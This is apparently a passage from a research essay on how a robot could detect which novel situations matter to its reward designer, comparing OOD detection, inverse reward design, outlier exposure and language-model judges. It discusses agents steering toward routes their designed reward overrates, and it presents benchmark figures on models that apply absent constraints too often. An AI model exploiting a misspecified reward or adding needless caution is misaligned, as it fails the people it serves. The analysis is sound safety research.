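The definitions give different answers partly because revision concerns what the designer wants, while disagreement concerns what the robot knows. We can measure both in units of reward. For the first, we use regret, which is how much of her intended reward a robot loses by following the designed reward. Suppose her true weights are −10 per cell for lava, −5 per cell for seedlings and 3 for the gold, and that she values wet dirt like dry dirt. The seedlings lie on the two-cell short cut, and the candidate weights for gold are −10, 0 and +1. The table compares this regret with the uninformativeness.

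| Novelty | Regret from following the designed reward | Uninformativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Lava | 19.3 | 2.7 |
| Seedlings | 9.3 | 0.3, as for ordinary grass |
| Gold | 1.2 | 0 |
| Wet dirt | 0 | 4.5 |

Wet dirt has the highest uncertainty but no relevance, while the seedlings matter a good deal and cause almost no uncertainty. The robot can compute only the uncertainty in the right-hand column, so a system that flags high values there would ask the designer about rain and never about seedlings.

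Uncertainty and relevance also change for different reasons. If the designer confirms that wet dirt is fine, the uncertainty about it disappears, though its relevance was zero all along. If the robot gets a better camera that can tell seedlings from grass, the uncertainty about seedlings rises while their relevance stays the same, so a rise in uncertainty can be an improvement.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection also involves both a fact and an estimate. Whether a photograph shows a new class is a fact about the photograph, and the OOD score is the detector's estimate of whether it does. Researchers can compare the two because the test images have labels. For the robot, nobody can determine whether a novelty is reward-relevant without the designer's true weights, so the Lavaland experimenters had to invent them.

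### Where the analogy breaks

A classifier's labels form a closed list, so anything without a label on it is new by definition. A designed reward doesn't mark anything as new, because it gives a number to everything the robot can sense. If the designer never considered lava, its reward of zero looks the same as a zero the designer chose deliberately. A reward also draws fewer distinctions than a set of labels. In Long and colleagues' definition, three classes can span a two-dimensional semantic space. A reward that gives each cell one number places all ground on a single line, where anything worth −0.2 is the same as grass.

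Unlike class membership, relevance varies in degree, from trivial to disastrous, and can be good or bad, as with the gold and the lava.

Whether something new is relevant also depends on what the robot can do about it, whereas a photograph of a fox shows a fox regardless of the viewer's options. Suppose the designer values the pot of gold at 3. If it is one cell from the path, it is relevant, because fetching it raises the total from 7.3 to 8.5. If it is three cells away, fetching it takes six extra steps and lowers the total to 4.9, so she would want the robot to drive past. Similarly, lava is harmless if a wall keeps the robot from reaching it. A detector that scores each image separately can't take any of this into account.

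The last difference is the most serious for safety. A classifier receives whatever images arrive, while an agent chooses where to go, based on where the designed reward is highest. Suppose a detector misses 5% of dangerous routes. If someone picked the robot's routes at random, the detector would let 5% of the dangerous ones through. But suppose 20 routes cross lava, the designed reward overrates all of them, and the detector's misses are independent. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The robot takes the best-scoring route that the detector hasn't flagged, so it ends up in the lava 64% of the time. An AUROC computed on random pairs of images doesn't measure this risk.

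An agent can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own behavior, without any change in its environment. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish environmental changes from mismatches that arise when a learning agent updates its policy and starts visiting states that its data covered poorly. They leave open how to work out from the data which part of the interaction changed, so a robot in an unfamiliar situation may not be able to tell whether its environment or its own policy changed.

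### Do labels have the same problem?

A defender of the analogy can reply that class labels also stand in for an unstated purpose. One person lists dog breeds as separate classes because breed matters for some use, while another lists only "dog". On this view, people choose the labels just as they design the reward, and both are short summaries of what a person cares about.

Suppose an app identifies mushrooms for people who want to eat them. It labels them by species, but its purpose is to keep people from being poisoned. A new species that is safe and tastes like a familiar one is a semantic shift, although it hardly matters to the user. A familiar species may become poisonous as it ages, but its label stays the same. A detector that followed the labels would therefore flag the safe new species and accept the poisonous aged mushroom.

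The reply is right about where the labels come from. If reward designers recorded their judgments of many kinds of ground, as annotators record the names of many objects, those judgments could support the same kind of detector, with the same kind of blind spots. The advantage of labels is that there are more of them. An annotator consults the purpose, at least indirectly, for each of thousands of images, while the delivery robot's designer expressed hers in three weights.

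But the reply doesn't cover differences caused by the system's own actions. The mushroom app only names what its users bring it. If the app controlled a robot that earned a point for every mushroom it labelled edible, the robot would look for mushrooms that the classifier overrates, and poisonous lookalikes would make up a much larger share of its basket than of the mushrooms in the forest.

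## What evidence could show which novelties matter to the designer?

The designer's three weights don't give the delivery robot enough evidence of what she wants. She could answer questions, write rewards for more situations, or list examples of things that matter. Other people or a language model could also judge on her behalf.

### Choosing a question

In the flight-booking example, Alice's finished reward revealed almost nothing about her dislike of overnight flights. In active inverse reward design, Mindermann and colleagues replace the finished reward with a series of small choices. In each round, Alice picks from a few reward functions the one whose behaviour she likes best. The program updates its estimate of her true reward as in ordinary inverse reward design, then chooses the next set.

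Because the program decides which rewards to offer, it can make Alice compare two options she would never have chosen. Suppose one reward would buy the $6 overnight flight and another an $8 daytime flight, both with a layover. Alice would prefer the $7 nonstop flight to either, but her choice between these two depends on how much she would pay to avoid flying overnight. As before, let β be 1 per dollar and let her true penalty for overnight flights be equally likely to be $0 or $3. She picks the $8 option 12% of the time if the penalty is $0 and 73% of the time if it is $3. If she picks it, the probability the program assigns to the $3 penalty rises from 50% to 86%. Her original reward raised it only to 50.4%.

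The program looks for the set of rewards with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over intended rewards of H(answer | intended reward).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the program can't predict Alice's answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty due to her own inconsistency, which would remain even if the program knew exactly what she wanted. The question about the $6 and $8 flights has an expected gain of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.007 bits for her original reward.

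Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program builds a set by repeatedly adding the reward that raises the gain most. This worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets. Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. One has 100 flights described by 20 features each, and in the other an agent moves towards hot objects and away from cold ones. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and actively chosen sets did better still.

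More answers did not help when the true reward was not among those the program considered. In one test, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the program considered only rewards that add up the features separately. Its uncertainty became low, but its regret in new environments stayed high.

A simulated Alice answered all the questions. She followed the same model of human choice, with the same β, that the program used to interpret her answers, so the results show how the method performs under ideal conditions. Like ordinary inverse reward design, the method learns nothing about features that are absent from training, so Mindermann and colleagues suggest actively choosing the training environments too. For example, the robot can ask about lava if a training map includes it.

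### One situation at a time

A designer can also learn what she left out by trying her reward on more maps. Usually she looks for one reward that works on all of them, and a change that fixes one map often spoils another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate reward for each map. Their program then treats each one as independent evidence about a single intended reward:

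P(w* | all designed rewards) ∝ P(w̃₁ | w*, M₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w*, M_N) × P(w*).

Here w̃₁ is the reward she wrote for map M₁, and so on up to map N.

Suppose the designer wants the robot to cross grass only if this saves a lot of time. On the first map, the robot has ten steps and can cross two cells of grass or three of dirt. If grass has weight g, the grass route earns 8 + 2g and the dirt route earns 7.3, so the robot stays on the dirt, as she wants, for any g below −0.35. On the second map, the grass route crosses only one cell of grass and earns 9 + g, while the dirt route still earns 7.3, so the robot crosses the grass, as she wants, for any g above −1.7. She gives grass a weight of −5 on the first map and 0 on the second. Each weight produces the wrong behavior on the other map, but if she designs carefully, together they imply that the true weight lies between −1.7 and −0.35.

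Ratner and colleagues tested the idea with 30 people who set reward weights for a grid world and 60 who set them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. On average, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one for all of them. The resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret in new environments, and participants rated the process 84.6% easier.

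In follow-up experiments that varied the maps, the advantage was smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. Separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With only two kinds, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. Participants spent longer on maps where few rewards produce the right route, but those maps led to lower regret. A designer who wants to teach the robot about grass should therefore choose maps on which most guesses about the reward for grass produce the wrong route.

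Ratner and colleagues showed participants the right route and asked for weights that produce it, to give everyone the same goal. So the studies measure how well people turn a known goal into weights. They don't show whether a designer would think to put something like lava or seedlings on a map, or would know what she wants the robot to do about it.

### A list of examples

Detection researchers have tried something close to giving the robot a short list of important novelties. The technique is outlier exposure, from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). A network trains on its usual labelled images and also on a collection of outliers, images that belong to none of its classes. Training minimises

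(loss on familiar images) + λ × (loss on outliers),

where λ sets how much the outliers count. For a classifier, the second loss is usually lowest when the network divides its probability evenly among the classes. With three classes, a network that is 98.7% sure an outlier is a cat has an outlier loss of 3.35, while one that gives each class a third has the minimum, 1.10. The 2018 paper reports that the cues a network learns in this way also help it to detect kinds of outlier it did not train on.

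Zhang and colleagues found that outlier exposure works mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers. The table compares the AUROC, in percent, of the softmax score after ordinary training with that of outlier exposure.

| Known classes | New classes | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.27 | 88.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 77.76 | 81.41 |
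| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 83.34 | 84.84 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 90.13 | 89.02 |

For CIFAR-100, the training outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes. None of these classes appeared in the test, but their images looked much like those in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On far-OOD images, several detectors trained without outliers did better than outlier exposure, including KNN at 82.40%. On ImageNet-200, training with the 800 remaining ImageNet classes as outliers slightly worsened the detection of far-OOD images.

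Li, Lu and colleagues gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines a third class for everything else, and trained that class on cups and skyscrapers. The classifier then put bottles and cans in the third class but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. They also found that outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 lowered a classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%, because it trained the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images.

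These results suggest that if the delivery robot's designer listed lava and a pot of gold, the robot would probably notice glowing coals, which look something like lava. It would probably miss the seedlings because they look far more like a familiar class than like anything on the list, which is also why the classifier struggled with hamsters. It might also become less confident on wet dirt. The designer would do better to list harmless changes too, with instructions to treat them as familiar, and to look for important things that resemble ordinary ground. Those things are the hardest to think of because they rarely attract attention.

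### Other people's judgement

A user who watches a robot fail might be able to tell which change caused the failure and whether it should matter. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* tests this idea. When the robot crashes while fetching a glass mug, the user demonstrates the right behaviour. A program then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act like the user, such as replacing the glass mug with a ceramic one. The user sees the result and says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the program creates copies of the demonstration with mugs of other materials and trains the robot on them.

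In a pilot study without this help, none of five users could pick out the relevant features better than chance. In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses, and they identified the changed feature significantly more often after seeing the altered scene. When their assigned goal depended on the feature, as in "go to the blue object", they correctly rejected the suggested change 79% of the time. The other 21% of the time, they would have approved training the robot to ignore a feature that mattered to their goal.

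The method assumes the program already has a list of features that might vary and can edit each one in an image. It also depends on somebody noticing a failure. A user might notice a crash at once but miss crushed seedlings, and lava might destroy the robot before it can be retrained.

People also reveal what matters to them through what they mention. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks people to describe why they prefer one example to another. The method treats the features they mention as relevant and creates extra training examples by swapping features that don't affect the preference. Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant makes sense if the person saw all the features and chose not to mention some. But it would be dangerous for the delivery robot to ignore lava, which its designer left out because she never thought of it.

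### Language models as judges

A language model is trained on a lot of text that shows what people care about, so it may be able to predict what a designer would say about something she never considered. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a task description, such as "bring me something to drink water out of", and asked whether each type of object and each colour was relevant. They then blanked out the parts of the robot's camera image that GPT-4 had labelled irrelevant and trained the robot on what remained.

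In a study with 18 people, the robots learned about as well from GPT-4's choices as from choices that people typed in, and people spent far less time correcting GPT-4's list than typing their own. The robots also coped better with new colours and distracting objects than robots trained on whole images. However, the study's standard for which features were truly relevant was the judgement of its first three authors. On a real robot, most failures happened when the system detected an object but captioned it badly. If a caption called the seedlings "grass", GPT-4 could not recognise them as important.

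A task description also leaves out personal preferences. A follow-up paper, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), describes a user who asks a robot to throw away a can and wants it to keep away from electronics, but doesn't say so. Nothing in the request indicates that a laptop matters, so GPT-4 doesn't mark it as relevant and the robot ignores it. The paper's method looks for two demonstrations that differ in a way the instructions don't explain. GPT-4 then suggests preferences that would explain the difference and gives each a probability. If none is clearly more probable than the others, the program asks the user.

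More recent tests measure how well language models infer what people leave unsaid. In *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), an agent receives a request such as "Delete old documents to free up space" and should infer that it must spare active projects and files without backups. The best of 16 models met all the requirements in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. This is not a good estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one leading model failed and at least one succeeded.

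Such tests can also reward indiscriminate caution. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, use the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. A model that always recommends driving gets this right, but it also recommends driving to someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a few words, so that a hidden constraint applies in one version and not in the other. Their measure is

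selectivity = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often the model chooses the option that respects the constraint when it applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that option when the constraint is gone. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0.

| Judge | Constraint applies (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
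| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint but came fourth on selectivity. The human figures are somewhat too favorable because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions. Changing the prompt led to an improvement in only one of twelve planned comparisons.

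For the delivery robot, a high p_R means stopping for wet dirt and a low p_A means driving into lava. The best models were about as selective as people on these questions, and newer ones may do better. But the questions test shared common sense, such as knowing that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. A language model could probably infer that a delivery robot should avoid lava, but not that this designer's neighbour planted rare seedlings on the verge.

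### A full-spectrum test for rewards

None of these studies mixes harmless changes with important ones that range from obvious to barely visible, which is what a full-spectrum benchmark does for classes. A similar test for rewards could start with a designer who writes a reward, watches the robot on a few training maps and adjusts the reward until she is satisfied. The test maps would then contain four groups:

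| Group | Examples | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Training situations | Dry dirt, grass | Accept |
| Harmless changes | Wet dirt, a chalk drawing on the path | Accept |
| Near relevant changes | Seedlings among grass, wet cement that resembles wet dirt | Flag |
| Far relevant changes | Lava, a pot of gold | Flag |

The harmless group needs some striking changes, like the chalk drawing, or a detector could do well just by flagging whatever looks strangest. Pairs such as wet dirt and wet cement, which look alike but call for different behaviour, would serve the same purpose as the paired car wash questions. Any training examples should come from different kinds of novelty than the test examples, as in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

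Several designers would label the test maps by reading a full description of each situation, including the fact that the seedlings are rare, and choosing the route they want. They could also answer that it depends. The robot would see only the camera image and the designed reward. A change would count as relevant if it altered the route the designers chose.

The raters' agreement should appear next to every score. Li, Zhang and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of five raters agreed and it met other conditions, which removed 41 of their 141 candidates. With two possible answers, five people flipping coins would agree that closely 37.5% of the time, so a modest rate of agreement would mean little. Disputed cases should stay in the results as a separate group because they show where relevance depends on the person.

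The main score could be the AUROC for ranking relevant changes above harmless ones, with near and far changes reported separately. Selectivity at a fixed threshold, meaning the share of relevant changes flagged minus the share of harmless ones flagged, would show whether a detector flags changes indiscriminately. For example, a detector that flags 19 of 20 relevant changes and 16 of 20 harmless ones has a selectivity of 0.15. One that flags 13 and 2 has a selectivity of 0.55, although it catches fewer relevant changes. The test should also measure the regret of the routes the robot takes, since a robot seeks out places where its reward is too high.

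The test should compare at least four judges: an ordinary OOD detector, a detector trained on labelled examples of relevant and harmless changes, a language model that reads the task description, and a designer who took no part in the labelling. That designer's results would show how much a person can infer about what other designers want.

The researchers should then keep the same images but change the robot's purpose. If the robot collects dry soil samples instead of delivering parcels, wet dirt becomes relevant. A detector that gives wet dirt the same score for both purposes is measuring appearance rather than relevance.

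The analogy between classes and rewards would gain support if the designers mostly agreed and the trained detector ranked new relevant changes well above new harmless ones, including the near ones, under both purposes. It would lose support if the detectors scored near or below 50% on near changes while the extra designer did well, because relevance would then be predictable, but not by the methods that work for classes. It would also lose support if only the language model succeeded, though a robot could still use the model's judgements. If the designers often disagreed, there would be no common labels to test against, and each robot would have to learn from its own designer.
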